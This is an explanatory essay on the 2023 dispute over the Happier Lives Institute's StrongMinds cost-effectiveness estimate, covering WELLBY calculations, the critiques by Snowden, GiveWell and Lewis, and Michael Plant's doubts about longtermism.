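# The 2023 StrongMinds Dispute and Michael Plant's Case for Comparing Causes by Wellbeing

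## Michael Plant's case for comparing causes by wellbeing, and his doubts about longtermism

The philosopher Michael Plant founded the Happier Lives Institute (HLI), a charity evaluator, in 2019. HLI ranks charities by how much they raise subjective wellbeing, meaning people's own reports of how they feel and how satisfied they are with their lives. Its best-known estimate is that a dollar given to StrongMinds, a charity that runs group therapy for depression in Africa, does several times as much good as a dollar given in cash to a poor household. In 2023 James Snowden, Gregory Lewis and other researchers found errors and weak evidence behind that estimate, as did the charity evaluator GiveWell. HLI accepted some of the criticisms, disputed others and revised its figures.

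The argument took place within effective altruism, a research field and social movement that looks for the best ways to help others. Many effective altruists hold some form of longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority. They worry most about existential risks, which are events that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Plant is sceptical of longtermism, so his work raises the question of whether people alive today should come first, as well as the narrower question of whether therapy helps them more than cash does. The StrongMinds figures are directly relevant only to the narrower question.

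### The WELLBY and some statistics

HLI measures benefits in WELLBYs. One WELLBY is a one-point rise on a 0–10 life satisfaction scale, lasting one year for one person. In an invented example, therapy lifts a woman with depression from 4 to 5 for two years, which is two WELLBYs. If her therapy cost $200, the charity produces 10 WELLBYs per $1,000. If $1,000 in cash lifts each of four family members by half a point for a year, it produces only two WELLBYs, so the therapy is "5 times cash", meaning five times as cost-effective. The usual benchmark for cash is GiveDirectly, a charity that gives money to poor households in Africa with no conditions attached.

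The main difficulty is finding real numbers to put in. Studies of therapy usually measure depression, using questionnaires with different scales, so researchers convert the results into effect sizes. An effect size is the difference between treated and untreated groups in standard deviations (SDs), which measure how widely scores spread around their average. If life satisfaction has an SD of 1.9 points, an effect of 0.16 SDs is a gain of about 0.3 points. An improvement of one SD that lasts a year is an SD-year.

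The most trusted evidence comes from randomised trials, in which researchers decide at random who gets the treatment, so that any differences between the groups at the start are due to chance. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate. That estimate can be very precise and still wrong if the studies were poor or if researchers never published the disappointing ones.

### From self-reports to mental health

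The method goes back to Plant's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Doing Good Badly?* (2019). Plant observed that Peter Singer and William MacAskill, two philosophers who helped to found effective altruism, both seemed to think that a good life is a happy one. Yet both chose charities mainly by income and by quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), which weight each year of life by how healthy it is. Plant argued that once we agree happiness is what matters, which of two charities produces more of it is a question of fact. He compared this to the question of whether a giraffe outweighs a buffalo, which anyone with working scales should settle by weighing the animals instead of guessing.

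To compare saving lives with reducing poverty, GiveWell polled its staff. Their aggregate answer was that doubling one person's consumption for a year is worth 2% as much as saving the life of a child under five. Plant wanted to replace such judgements with measured effects on happiness.

By happiness, Plant means the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience. The best way to measure it is to prompt people at random moments and ask how they feel, but few studies do this because it is inconvenient for everyone involved. He therefore settled for life satisfaction, which people can report in under 30 seconds. Across countries, life evaluations and feelings correlate at about 0.55 to 0.62. Among individuals, one study found a correlation of only 0.38. A given change in income also affects people's feelings only 40% as much as it affects their life satisfaction. So if Plant is right about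 what happiness is, a life satisfaction scale overstates how much cash increases it.

Another problem is whether a point on the scale means the same for one person as for another. Plant listed six conditions that would together guarantee this and thought four of them safe to assume. His best evidence on culture is that immigrants to Canada from over 100 countries report much the same average and spread of life satisfaction as other Canadians, which would be surprising if each culture used the scale differently. He was less sure that people keep using the scale in the same way over time, or that everyone has the same capacity for happiness. He advised treating the scores as comparable until someone shows otherwise, and then correcting them. That seems reasonable, though the doubt about time matters particularly for therapy, since a patient may mean something different by a 5 after treatment.

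When Plant looked at the data on wellbeing, mental health stood out. In surveys that followed the same people from year to year in a rich country, a diagnosis of depression or anxiety affected life satisfaction about six times as much as a doubling of income. QALYs miss this because their weights come from asking members of the public how many years of life they would give up to avoid a condition. People said they would give up about 15% of their remaining years to be cured of "some difficulty walking", and about the same to be cured of moderate anxiety or depression. Among people who live with these conditions, anxiety or depression is associated with a loss of life satisfaction ten times as great as that for difficulty walking, and a loss in daily mood eighteen times as great.

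Plant's main explanation was that we forecast our own feelings badly. A walking stick is easy to picture, so we dwell on it and forget that we would get used to it. We do not get used to depression in the same way. He thought evolution gave a reason to expect this, because pain, hunger and sadness exist to make us act and would stop working if they faded. With income, he put more weight on comparison than on adaptation. People judge their income against their neighbours', and in the same survey data, other people's losses roughly cancelled one person's gain from a doubled income. Plant did not apply that result to the very poor, for whom he thought extra money plausibly does raise total happiness. He also allowed that the public may value things besides happiness when they trade away years of life, in which case the QALY weights need not be a mistake.

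### Comparing causes means comparing solutions

None of this yet shows that anyone should give money to mental health, because a huge problem may have no good remedy. Plant's thesis is stricter on this point than much of the writing on cause selection.

Effective altruists often rank causes by scale, solvability and neglectedness. In the formal version, scale is the good done per percentage point of the problem solved; solvability is the share solved per percentage increase in resources; and neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources that an extra dollar brings. Multiplied together, the three give the good done per extra dollar. Plant agreed that we can sometimes rule out a whole cause on one of these grounds, as a traveller might rule out a country without studying its towns. But we need numbers to rank the remaining causes, and he could not see how to get them except by evaluating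 particular solutions. So comparing two causes means comparing the best things we know how to do about each.

A general claim about happiness thus came to rest on one charity, StrongMinds. In the last chapter, Plant estimated what it achieves in a unit identical to the WELLBY. For GiveDirectly, he took a measured gain of 0.16 SDs, or about 0.3 points, and assumed that it lasted a year and reached all five members of a household. With an average transfer of $750, this gives 2.0 WELLBYs per $1,000.

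Estimating StrongMinds' effect took more guesswork, because no study had measured its effect on life satisfaction. Plant started from British data, in which depression or anxiety lowers life satisfaction by 0.7 points, and estimated that treatment closes a bit over two-fifths of the gap between patients and everyone else, or 0.3 points. He cut this by a third for caution, assumed the benefit would last about four years, and divided by a cost of $102 per patient. This gave 7.4 WELLBYs per $1,000, around 4 times the figure for cash. When he converted life satisfaction into happiness, the ratio rose to 13.

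Little of this came from StrongMinds' own patients. The charity had run its own trial, whose results on depression closely matched the British figures, but the women in its control group had not wanted the therapy. Plant acknowledged the weakness. He predicted that critics would find the result less promising on closer inspection and would say that nobody should move their donations yet, and he wrote, "I think this objection is probably correct." He aimed to show that a wellbeing comparison was possible and could turn up new candidates. In other respects he was generous to cash, since he credited the whole household with the full benefit of a transfer but counted only the patient for therapy.

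The comparison with bednets was less conclusive. The Against Malaria Foundation gives out nets that save children's lives, and valuing a saved life in WELLBYs requires a neutral point, the level of life satisfaction at which living is no better than not existing. Plant assumed that a saved child would live 60 more years at the Kenyan average of 4.4 out of 10. With the neutral point at 4, nets produce 6.9 WELLBYs per $1,000, slightly fewer than StrongMinds. At 3 they produce 24, far more than StrongMinds, and at 0 about 75. At 5, saving the child counts as harm, which Plant found hard to believe. He quoted a cost of $4,500 per life but divided by $3,500. Using the higher cost lowers the nets' figures by about a fifth but doesn't change the ranking. Plant had no answer to where the neutral point belongs.

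### Present people and possible people

HLI later compared StrongMinds with the same alternatives, cash transfers and bednets. Plant's doubts about longtermism, which he set out in his thesis, may explain why it did not also compare StrongMinds with work on existential risk.

On the total view, an outcome is better the more total wellbeing it contains, including the wellbeing of people who would not otherwise exist. The loss from extinction therefore includes every happy life that might have followed. On a person-affecting view, making people better off matters, but creating happy people is not in itself good. Plant is sympathetic to person-affecting views, but he also worked out what follows from the total view. He supposed that humanity could last another 100,000 years with seven billion people in each century, that the risk of extinction this century is 1%, and that spending $1 billion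 a year would reduce it to 0.99%. He calculated that $10,000 would then save 700 future lives in expectation, while the same amount spent on bednets would save two children, making extinction risk reduction over 300 times as good. His inputs actually give 70 lives and a ratio of 35, which is still large enough to favour reducing extinction risk on the total view.

In an online exchange with Lewis, who wanted effective altruists to concentrate on existential risk, Plant agreed that mental health, like poverty and physical health, will look like a waste of time to anyone who cares about the far future. He added that people who care about the present and people who care about the far future are two different audiences, and that the question for the first group was whether to fund mental health or poverty relief. His thesis likewise offers no argument that people with other priorities should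 reconsider them.

### The review of *What We Owe The Future*

Plant did offer arguments four years later, in a review of William MacAskill's book *What We Owe The Future* (2022). The book rests longtermism on three premises: future people count, there could be lots of them, and we can make their lives go better. The review, *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future* (Plant, 2023), appeared in the philosophy journal Utilitas in August 2023, a month after Lewis published his critique of the StrongMinds estimate. Plant wrote that he had wanted to share MacAskill's enthusiasm but found the case unpersuasive.

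Plant first objects that MacAskill's conclusion doesn't follow from his premises. Philosophers also matter, there could be many of them, and we can make their lives go better, yet nobody would conclude that helping philosophers is a key moral priority. To show that the far future is a priority, MacAskill would have to compare it with something else, such as global poverty, and his book doesn't do this. The objection is fair, but a longtermist can accept it without giving up much, because the missing comparison is easy to supply, and Plant's own thesis includes one.

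Plant's next, deeper objection is to MacAskill's comparison of distance in time to distance in space, on which people thousands of years away count as much as people thousands of miles away. Plant replies that people on the other side of the world exist whatever we do, while people of the far future are mostly hypothetical. Whether they ever live depends on our choices, and it's far from obvious that we can benefit or harm someone who may never exist. Even if humanity survives, a policy we adopt now will change who meets whom and who is born. If Bob is born instead of Angela, we haven't made the future better for Angela, and Plant doubts that we have made it better for Bob, who would otherwise not have existed. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. MacAskill responds by adopting something very close to the total view, on which a happier Bob makes the world better even if he makes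 it better for no one in particular. Plant objects that MacAskill calls the book's premises simple and uncontroversial but relies on a view that philosophers dispute fiercely, and defends it in about four pages.

Longtermists have two good replies. First, indifference to creating happy people weakens only the case for making the future long. It leaves plenty of reason to make the future good, assuming there is going to be one, and so to care about the climate, political institutions or how AI systems behave. Second, the Angela and Bob argument also applies to acts that almost everyone thinks are monstrous, such as burying millions of landmines set to go off in 200 years. Burying them would alter who is born, so by the same reasoning the mines would make things worse for nobody in particular.

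When a longtermist blogger put these points to him, Plant replied that he had claimed only that the case gets weaker, and that the damage in practice is severe because longtermists work chiefly on preventing extinction. He also said that a large minority of the philosophers he meets support person-affecting views, and that a short book review was not the place to refute longtermism. He did not address the landmines, and it is hard to see how he could keep the strong form of the non-identity argument without doing so.

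His third objection is that nobody has shown we can shape the far future on purpose. Longtermism, he wrote, "looks dangerously like altruism for megalomaniacs." MacAskill's longest example is the abolition of slavery, which he thinks might not have happened without the early abolitionists. Plant doubts this, because the ideas of campaigning for the rights of women, gay people and animals each seem to have occurred to many people at around the same time. Even if the abolitionists did bring the end of slavery forward by 300 years, which would be a magnificent achievement, that is a very short time compared with the million years in the book's subtitle. Plant sees no reason to expect success where others have failed unless something is different now, and he is suspicious of claims that our own time is special.

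But people gained the means to destroy civilisation less than a century ago, and no track record is needed to show that extinction would last. So the third objection has most force against attempts to steer humanity's values or institutions over millennia, and rather little against attempts to keep humanity alive. The objection about hypothetical people, by contrast, has most force against keeping humanity alive for the sake of future generations. Someone who accepts both objections has little reason left to be a longtermist. A reader who holds the total view can reject the objection about hypothetical people, which leaves the case for reducing extinction risk about as strong as before.

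Finally, Plant asks what longtermism would change. MacAskill recommends work on pandemics, war, liberal institutions and artificial general intelligence (AGI), all of which we already have reason to care about. Plant notes that OpenAI released GPT-4 between the book's publication and his review, and that AGI "now seems a very present concern". He offers this as evidence against the book's promise of a moral revolution. Longtermists would reply that the revolution lies in how much we spend on these causes, and few governments spend as if the whole future were at stake. The remark also creates a problem for Plant, because if AGI threatens people who are alive today, work on it competes with therapy and bednets for money from people who share his moral view.

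### Extinction risk without future generations

In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, Gregory Lewis (2018) had already tried to work out how that competition would go. He counted only the years of life that people alive at the time would lose to extinction. There were 7.6 billion of them, with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, so if extinction came tomorrow they would lose an average of 32.5 years each, or 247 billion years in total. He assumed a 1% risk of extinction, spread evenly over the century, and a project costing $1 billion a year that would reduce that risk by a relative 1%. Each year's spending would then save about 330,000 years of life in expectation.

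Simple division gives about $3,000 per life-year. Lewis reported a range of $1,500 to $26,000 with a mean of $9,200. His mean is presumably higher because he used ranges instead of single values as inputs, and a few very high cost estimates raise the average. He thought this was worse value than the best global health charities offer, but better than rich countries get from healthcare spending at the margin. He was arguing against the common belief that existential risk stops mattering once we give up the total view.

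In his thesis, Plant used the estimate to argue that saving children is clearly better on a person-affecting view, since bednets buy a year of life for about $75. He added that for anyone who counts only people alive now, preventing a catastrophe is worth less the later it would strike, because fewer of those people would still be alive. Lewis had already made much the same point.

Neither of them compared the figure with StrongMinds, but we can calculate an upper limit by assuming that each year of life saved is worth the full ten points of the scale, which is far too generous. At $9,200 per year of life, reducing extinction risk yields at most about 1.1 WELLBYs per $1,000, compared with Plant's figures of 2.0 for cash and 7.4 for StrongMinds. Even at Lewis's most optimistic figure of $1,500, the maximum is 6.7.

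All of this depends on the 1% risk and on how much it costs to reduce it. Lewis said his inputs were conservative by the standards of people who work on the far future, and that raising either one tenfold would make the work ten times as cost-effective. A commenter on his post assumed a one-in-ten chance that AI kills everyone within 50 years, and that an extra $1 billion would cut that risk by a hundredth. That comes to $125 per life saved, far cheaper than bednets, even without counting future people. Plant's review gives no figure for the risk from AGI, so it's unclear how far his estimate would be from the commenter's.

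## HLI's estimate for StrongMinds and the corrections by James Snowden and GiveWell

In his thesis, Plant estimated that StrongMinds was about 4 times as cost-effective as cash transfers, based mostly on British data. In October 2021 the Happier Lives Institute (HLI) replaced that estimate with one of 12 times, with a 95% interval of 4 to 24. The new estimate drew on two meta-analyses, covering 45 studies of cash transfers and 39 of therapy, all from low- and middle-income countries. HLI found no therapy study that had measured life satisfaction or happiness, so it used results for depression, anxiety and distress.

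HLI estimated that therapy and cash did fairly similar amounts of good per person. A $1,000 transfer raised the recipient's wellbeing by 0.24 SDs at first, and the gain took almost nine years to fade, for a total of 1.1 SD-years. StrongMinds' therapy raised a patient's wellbeing by 0.79 SDs at first, and the gain faded in five years, for a total of 1.7 SD-years. But delivering the transfer cost $1,185, while treating a patient cost only $128, and HLI attributed 87% of the gap in cost-effectiveness to this difference in cost.

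These figures counted only the benefit to the recipient. Critics, including Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of effective altruist causes, objected that families share money. In February 2022 HLI therefore added household spillovers, the benefits to the people a recipient lives with. It estimated that each of them benefits 86% as much as the recipient from cash and 53% as much from therapy. This lowered its estimate for StrongMinds to about 9 times the cost-effectiveness of cash and widened the interval to 2–100.

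### The 2022 recommendation and the "top-rated" label

The Happier Lives Institute wrote in *Our 2022 charity recommendation* (November 2022) that it could "confidently recommend" StrongMinds as the best way it knew to help others with money. A year earlier it had described its preference for StrongMinds over GiveWell's life-improving charities as weakly held. Since then it had studied two more alternatives, deworming pills and bednets. Deworming looked at best half as cost-effective as therapy, and GiveWell had just dropped it from its list of top charities. The estimates for bednets ranged from 1.3 times better than StrongMinds to 12 times worse, depending on how bad we think it is to die young. But the Institute's estimate for StrongMinds had become lower and much less certain since 2021, which makes the new confidence hard to justify.

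Around the new year, a blogger called Simon_M argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that StrongMinds should not yet have a "top-rated" label. He was criticizing Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity and had taken the rating from another evaluator, Founders Pledge. StrongMinds had said in four consecutive quarterly reports that its patients' depression scores fell by an average of 13 points on a 27-point scale. In one of its early trials, patients had improved by 4.5 points more than the control group. People often seek help at a low point and recover anyway, and some may have exaggerated their symptoms in the hope of getting money or goods. The charity had once reported that 99% of patients were free of depression after treatment, but later lowered its figures because the people running the therapy had also been assessing the patients. It had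 said it would publish a follow-up of later patients but had not done so.

Joel McGuire, who had carried out HLI's analysis, replied that it didn't rest on these numbers. StrongMinds' own controlled trials supplied only 21% of the estimated effect, and trials of similar programmes supplied the rest. He said GiveWell judges bednets in much the same way, using trials that other organisations ran. He conceded that HLI should have told readers that StrongMinds' headline figures were implausible. His reply answers the charge that HLI took the charity's word for its success. But it also means that the estimate depends on the quality of the wider research on therapy, where publication bias turned out to be a serious worry, and on how similar those other programmes are to StrongMinds.

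### How HLI got to 77 WELLBYs

HLI calculated that therapy gives each patient 1.69 SD-years. The average patient lives with 4.85 other people, and each of them gets 53% of her benefit, so the rest of the household together gains 4.85 × 0.53 = 2.57 times as much as she does. One SD of life satisfaction is 2.17 points on the 0–10 scale, and HLI assumed that an improvement of one SD in depression is worth one SD of life satisfaction. By this time it put the cost at $170 per person. Therefore:

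1.69 × (1 + 2.57) × 2.17 = 13.1 WELLBYs per patient

13.1 ÷ $170 × $1,000 = 77 WELLBYs per $1,000

Cash transfers yield about 8 WELLBYs per $1,000, including the effects on the recipient's household. StrongMinds yields between 9 and 10 times as much, a ratio HLI quoted at various times as 9, 9.5 and "~10".

Without the spillover to the household, the estimated benefit of therapy falls to 22 WELLBYs, so more than 70% of the estimated benefit goes to people who never attend a session. HLI had 39 studies of therapy's effect on patients but only three of its effect on the people they live with.

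### Snowden's objection

James Snowden (2023) re-examined those three studies in *Why I don't agree with HLI's estimate of household spillovers from therapy*. He had written the first version of Founders Pledge's mental health report and by then worked at Open Philanthropy, but was writing in a personal capacity.

In one study, researchers gave group therapy to people looking after children with nodding syndrome, a neurological illness that causes seizures, and added material about the illness to the sessions. In another, therapists treated depressed mothers of children with psychiatric illnesses and taught them how to handle their relationships with those children. Each team then measured the effect on one sick child per family. Snowden pointed out that the therapists were trying to help these children, who probably also depend on their carers more than most relatives do. StrongMinds treats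 women for their own depression. HLI nevertheless took the effect on the family member most likely to benefit and applied it to all five or so people in a patient's home. It had noticed that the families in these studies were unusual, but said it didn't know whether this made the estimate too high or too low. Snowden argued that it was too high, which seems much more likely.

In the third study, the patients were children with post-traumatic stress after road accidents, and the relatives were their parents. HLI had recorded a gain of 0.35 SDs in the parents' mental health. Snowden checked the original table and found that, on the questionnaire HLI had used, these parents had got worse compared with parents whose children were still waiting for treatment.

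McGuire replied the same day, under the heading "I blundered". HLI's code reverses the sign of any result where a high score means worse health. He had already reversed this one in an earlier step, so the code reversed it again and made a harmful effect appear beneficial.

Correcting the sign lowers the spillover from 53% to 38%. The estimate becomes 1.69 × (1 + 4.85 × 0.38) × 2.17, or 10.4 WELLBYs per patient and 61 per $1,000. HLI used unrounded inputs and got 10.5 per patient and 62 per $1,000, which is 7.5 times the figure for cash transfers.

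The correction fixed a mistake but did not strengthen the evidence. Snowden doubted that treating the children had harmed their parents, since the differences were small and another questionnaire gave a result in the opposite direction. He thought we could learn little from that study either way. The other two studies still had the problems he had described. He guessed that the spillover was 5–25%, which would make StrongMinds 3 to 6 times as cost-effective as cash transfers, but he called this guess speculative.

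McGuire found these criticisms "pretty reasonable" and said he would give the three studies less weight, but he wasn't sure what to use instead. From a quick look at surveys of how relatives' mental health moves together, he got a spillover of about 20%, after guessing how much of the resemblance comes from shared genes or from people marrying others like themselves. At 20%, the yield is about 42 WELLBYs, or 5 times cash. But similar studies of unemployment pointed to 57%, and he thought a mother's mental health was especially important to her children. HLI kept the 38%. McGuire was right that even modest spillovers matter, because in a household of five, a 25% spillover doubles the total benefit.

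### GiveWell's version of the sum

A month later, GiveWell published its own assessment. It kept the structure of HLI's model and the initial effect of 0.8 SDs, which was close to GiveWell's estimate from a brief review, but changed nearly everything else.

It multiplied the initial effect by 0.8 because patients may say they feel better to please the people who helped them, by 0.85 for publication bias, and by 0.75 because programmes tend to work less well at scale than in trials. That leaves 0.41 SDs. In HLI's model each SD at the start adds up to 2.1 SD-years before the benefit fades. GiveWell used 1.7, so each patient gets 0.69 SD-years. The rest of the sum is:

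0.69 × (1 + 4.3 × 0.15) × 1.56 ÷ $105 × $1,000 = 17 WELLBYs per $1,000

| | HLI, 2022 | HLI, corrected | GiveWell, best guess | GiveWell, pessimistic | GiveWell, optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD-years per patient | 1.69 | 1.69 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 1.17 |
| Other household members | 4.85 | 4.85 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| Household spillover | 53% | 38% | 15% | 5% | 25% |
| Life satisfaction points per SD | 2.17 | 2.17 | 1.56 | 1.22 | 1.95 |
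| Cost per person | $170 | $170 | $105 | $130 | $90 |
| WELLBYs per $1,000 | 77 | 62 | 17 | 3 | 57 |
| Times cash | 9.5 | 7.5 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 7.5 |

GiveWell reported its result as 2.3 times cash, although the rounded figures of 17 and 8 suggest 2.1. It also estimated that StrongMinds was about a quarter as valuable as GiveWell's own marginal grants, the ones it would fund with its next dollar, with a range of roughly 5% to 80%. So GiveWell preferred its own grants even when it was as optimistic about StrongMinds as HLI was.

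GiveWell acknowledged that much of this was guesswork. It called its discounts for participants answering to please the researchers, for publication bias and for scale "subjective guesses", the adjustment to the value of a standard deviation "highly subjective", and the adjustment for duration "highly speculative". It also had little confidence in the 15% spillover figure.

GiveWell did not object here to measuring wellbeing, and praised the approach as an independent check on its own judgements about what matters. The choice of measure affected the result far less than the discounts did. When GiveWell redid the comparison using disability-adjusted life-years, a standard measure of the burden of illness, StrongMinds came out about 20% as cost-effective as a marginal grant, instead of 25%.

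### HLI's answers

Plant and McGuire replied in the Happier Lives Institute's *Response to GiveWell's assessment of StrongMinds* (2023). Plant was pleased that GiveWell had used WELLBYs and had still found therapy better than cash. He was less happy that a series of fairly modest discounts had cut the estimated benefit per patient by 83%, from 10.5 WELLBYs to 1.8. The Happier Lives Institute judged that the evidence clearly supported only 5% of that cut. It found another 45% plausible but of uncertain size, attributed 35% to different intuitions about spillovers, and thought the evidence didn't support the remaining 15%, which concerned how long the benefit lasts.

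Spillovers accounted for about a third of the gap. McGuire's only addition to his reply to Snowden on this point was a promising new source of data, a trial in Ghana that had surveyed both partners in a couple when one of them had therapy.

Another third came from converting depression scores into life satisfaction. GiveWell took off 10% because someone free of depression isn't necessarily satisfied with life. It took off a further 20% because women who all have depression probably differ less in life satisfaction than the general public, which would make one SD worth fewer points. McGuire checked the second claim in data from Britain, Australia, South Africa and Kenya, and found that life satisfaction varied about 4% more among depressed people. This is his best reply, because the data contradicted GiveWell's guess. He still accepted a discount of up to 15% for the conversion as a whole,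 partly because he worried that selecting patients by depression scores inflates the effect sizes in therapy trials.

GiveWell had some evidence that therapy becomes less effective at scale. StrongMinds used fewer sessions and slightly less training than the 2003 Ugandan trial on which it modelled its programme. When a charity in South Africa expanded a similar programme quickly, researchers found no effect on depression. McGuire agreed that the estimate should be lowered for this reason, but he asked where the figure of 25% came from and said he would go up to 20%.

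GiveWell and McGuire disagreed more sharply about how long the benefits last. GiveWell doubted that four to eight weeks of group therapy could help for years, and knew of no study of this kind of therapy in a poor country that had followed patients beyond 15 months. McGuire cited two long-term trials of other therapies in which the benefits lasted better than his model predicts. In one, about 200 experts had forecast the effect after four and a half years, and their median forecast was almost a third too low. He also accused GiveWell of double counting, because it had reduced both the size and the duration of the benefit out of the same worry about scale. I would not call that double counting in itself, since a badly run programme could well have effects that are both smaller and shorter. However, GiveWell gave no reason for the size of either cut.

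As for patients who say what researchers want to hear, HLI cited a trial with 1,545 participants in which interviewers announced the result they expected, and the answers hardly changed. GiveWell replied that an interviewer's remark is unlikely to undo a belief formed over weeks of therapy. McGuire thought the problem would also affect studies of cash, and allowed a discount of up to 5%. He accepted that publication bias might justify a cut of 10–25% and was working on a better estimate. He also thought GiveWell's lower figures for household size were reasonable.

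HLI also agreed with GiveWell about the cost and noted that StrongMinds now reported only $74 per person for 2022. Yet HLI kept $170 in its own estimate. At $105 per person, its corrected estimate would have been 100 WELLBYs per $1,000 instead of 62, though McGuire worried that the savings might have made the therapy worse.

Plant wrote that HLI was more uncomfortable than GiveWell with departing from the data, and acknowledged that it might be too strict. But leaving out a discount is also a judgement, because it sets the bias at zero. HLI's 38% spillover and one-for-one conversion also went well beyond what anyone had measured in StrongMinds' patients. If we apply the largest discounts that McGuire called plausible for conversion, scale and response bias, and use a household of 4.8 people, the benefit falls to about 5.8 WELLBYs per patient. This gives 34 WELLBYs per $1,000 at the old cost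 and 55 at the new one, which is roughly 4 to 7 times as cost-effective as cash transfers. HLI's later revisions also fell between GiveWell's 17 and HLI's earlier 62.

### The comparison with bednets

GiveWell's marginal grants go mainly to charities that save lives, so it had to value a life in WELLBYs to compare them with therapy. It used deprivationism, the view that death is bad because of the good life it takes away. On this view, the loss is the years lost multiplied by how far the person's life satisfaction would have been above the neutral point. HLI had assumed that the average person saved by nets is 20, would live to 70, and would have a life satisfaction of 4.95. With GiveWell's neutral point of 0.5, saving that person is worth (4.95 − 0.5) × 50, or about 223 WELLBYs. At $3,000 per life, this comes to 74 WELLBYs per $1,000. HLI added about 6 more for the grief that families are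 spared and for higher incomes. GiveWell's own model gave 70, about four times its figure for StrongMinds.

GiveWell also thought HLI's original estimate had strange implications. It implied that treating 19 women for depression does as much good as saving one child under five, while GiveWell's best guess was 137 women. Plant had turned to wellbeing data because he distrusted intuitions about such comparisons, so he had little reason to defer to one here.

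He complained that GiveWell had chosen assumptions that greatly favour saving lives and had said too little about the alternatives. GiveWell admitted in a note that its assumptions give one of the highest values for preventing a death, but it didn't examine how the ranking would change under others. Epicureans hold that death isn't bad for the person who dies, so on their view nets have only side benefits. On the time-relative interest account, an infant loses less by dying than an older child does, because its psychological connection to its future is weaker. The neutral point is also very uncertain. GiveWell's figure came from a survey in Kenya and Ghana that put the question to 70 people. A small HLI survey in Britain suggested 1.3, and a larger one by other researchers in the United States, Brazil and China suggested 2.5.

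McGuire said he would personally put the neutral point near 2 and divide his confidence about equally among the three views of death. On those assumptions, nets produce 29 WELLBYs per $1,000, which is less than half of HLI's estimate of 62 for StrongMinds but well above GiveWell's 17. Nets would fall to 17 only if we accepted the Epicurean view of death or put the neutral point above about 3 or 4. For someone who shares McGuire's philosophical views, the choice between therapy and nets therefore depends on whether HLI's or GiveWell's discounts are right.

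## Gregory Lewis's July 2023 critique and Plant's replies

In July 2023 the Happier Lives Institute asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum for money. It had reserves for about six months and needed at least $205,000 to run for another year, and Plant thought it could use up to $1,020,000. He listed the roughly $250,000 it had steered to StrongMinds over the previous giving season among its achievements. He also wrote that all the major actors in the field had come round to measuring wellbeing, and linked to Snowden's post as an example. Snowden replied that his own post was largely critical, and Plant changed "all" to "many" and removed Snowden's name.

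Lewis commented that the $250,000 should count against HLI. Researchers independent of StrongMinds were running a randomised trial of its therapy, and he forecast that the therapy would turn out somewhere between useless and twice as good as cash. He promised HLI $5,000 if the trial found an effect above d = 0.4, half of what HLI expected. He said he was attacking a charity in the middle of a fundraiser and ought to pay something if he was wrong. The trial found effects of around 0.1, so he did not have to pay.

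Lewis put his chance of having to pay at a little over 30%. In GiveWell's calculation, an initial effect of 0.41 makes StrongMinds 2.3 times as cost-effective as cash, so 0.4 is near the top of the range he forecast. A one-in-three chance that the effect exceeds 0.4 is rather high for a forecast that he said "we can be pretty sure" about. He was much more confident that HLI's own figure was wrong, and put the chance of an effect of 0.6 or more at 8%.

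Lewis also thought that honest mistakes could not easily explain HLI's record and that its agenda had corrupted its judgement. When Plant objected, Lewis set out his evidence at length.

### StrongMinds' own trial and a mistyped one

StrongMinds ran a trial in 2020 and reported an effect of 1.72 standard deviations, which is very large for therapy. Plant, replying for the Happier Lives Institute (HLI), agreed that the effect was surprisingly large and said that was why HLI had never put much weight on the result. HLI's estimate from all the evidence was 0.82 standard deviations.

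Lewis re-examined HLI's table. HLI had combined its meta-analysis with five studies that it treated as direct evidence about StrongMinds. It gave the 1.72 trial a weight of 13%, the joint highest of the five, and no single study in the meta-analysis had a higher weight. Yet HLI had listed the trial's quality as "unknown", because StrongMinds had supplied only the results and a few details.

Plant replied that StrongMinds' own work still had relatively little weight, and that Lewis's first comment might lead a casual reader to think HLI had used nothing else. If we treat HLI's estimate as a simple weighted average, removing the trial lowers it from 0.82 to about 0.69. So Plant is right that HLI's conclusion didn't depend on this trial, but the trial still accounts for about a sixth of the estimate, which is a lot for a study that HLI had not read in full.

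Another of the five was a 2007 trial by Bolton and colleagues. HLI recorded 31 participants instead of 314, and an effect of 1.79, whereas Lewis calculated about 0.5. HLI said it gave the trial little weight partly because the sample was very small, so the first error reduced the impact of the second. Correcting both would still lower the estimate, because the larger sample would justify giving more weight to a below-average effect. Plant did not respond to this point.

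### Registered trials and small studies

When researchers register a trial before it starts, others can notice if they later leave it unpublished or change what they measure. HLI had recorded which of the therapy studies in its analysis were registered, but had not used that information in the published results. Lewis used it and found an average effect of about 1.4 standard deviations in the unregistered studies and about 0.3 in the registered ones. Registration accounted for three-quarters of the variation between studies, while HLI's own models had explained little of it.

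Lewis checked the registration status of all 46 studies himself and tried adding other explanations, such as the type of therapy. None reduced the gap by more than about a fifth. He also reported that studies with better control groups found larger effects, which favored HLI.

Registration is a crude sign of quality. The average across all 46 studies was about 0.5, so if each counted roughly equally, only about nine were unregistered. But three of the five studies that HLI used as direct evidence were unregistered, including both of StrongMinds' own. Lewis accepted that HLI had not known about the pattern, but said that it should now withdraw the analysis and the recommendation. Plant's reply did not mention registration, although this was probably Lewis's most damaging finding.

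Lewis had raised a related problem six months earlier, after another commenter, Ryan Briggs, asked why HLI had not published a funnel plot, which charts each study's effect against its precision. If no studies are missing, the small ones scatter evenly on both sides of the average. The small therapy studies HLI used skewed heavily towards large effects, as they would if researchers had left disappointing results unpublished. The cash studies it used did not show this pattern.

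How much this matters depends on how we average the studies. A fixed-effect model assumes that every study measures the same true effect and that results differ only by chance. It weights each study by 1/v, where v is the variance of its estimate, so large studies get most of the weight. A random-effects model assumes that the true effect varies between studies, and weights each study by 1/(v + τ²), where τ² is the variance of the true effects. When τ² is large relative to v, small studies count nearly as much as large ones.

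Suppose a large study with a standard error of 0.05 finds an effect of 0.1, and a small one with a standard error of 0.3 finds 0.9. The fixed-effect model gives the large study 36 times the weight, for an average of 0.12. If τ² is 0.25, the random-effects model gives it only 1.3 times the weight, for an average of 0.44. In HLI's therapy data, the random-effects average was 0.52 and the fixed-effect average was 0.18.

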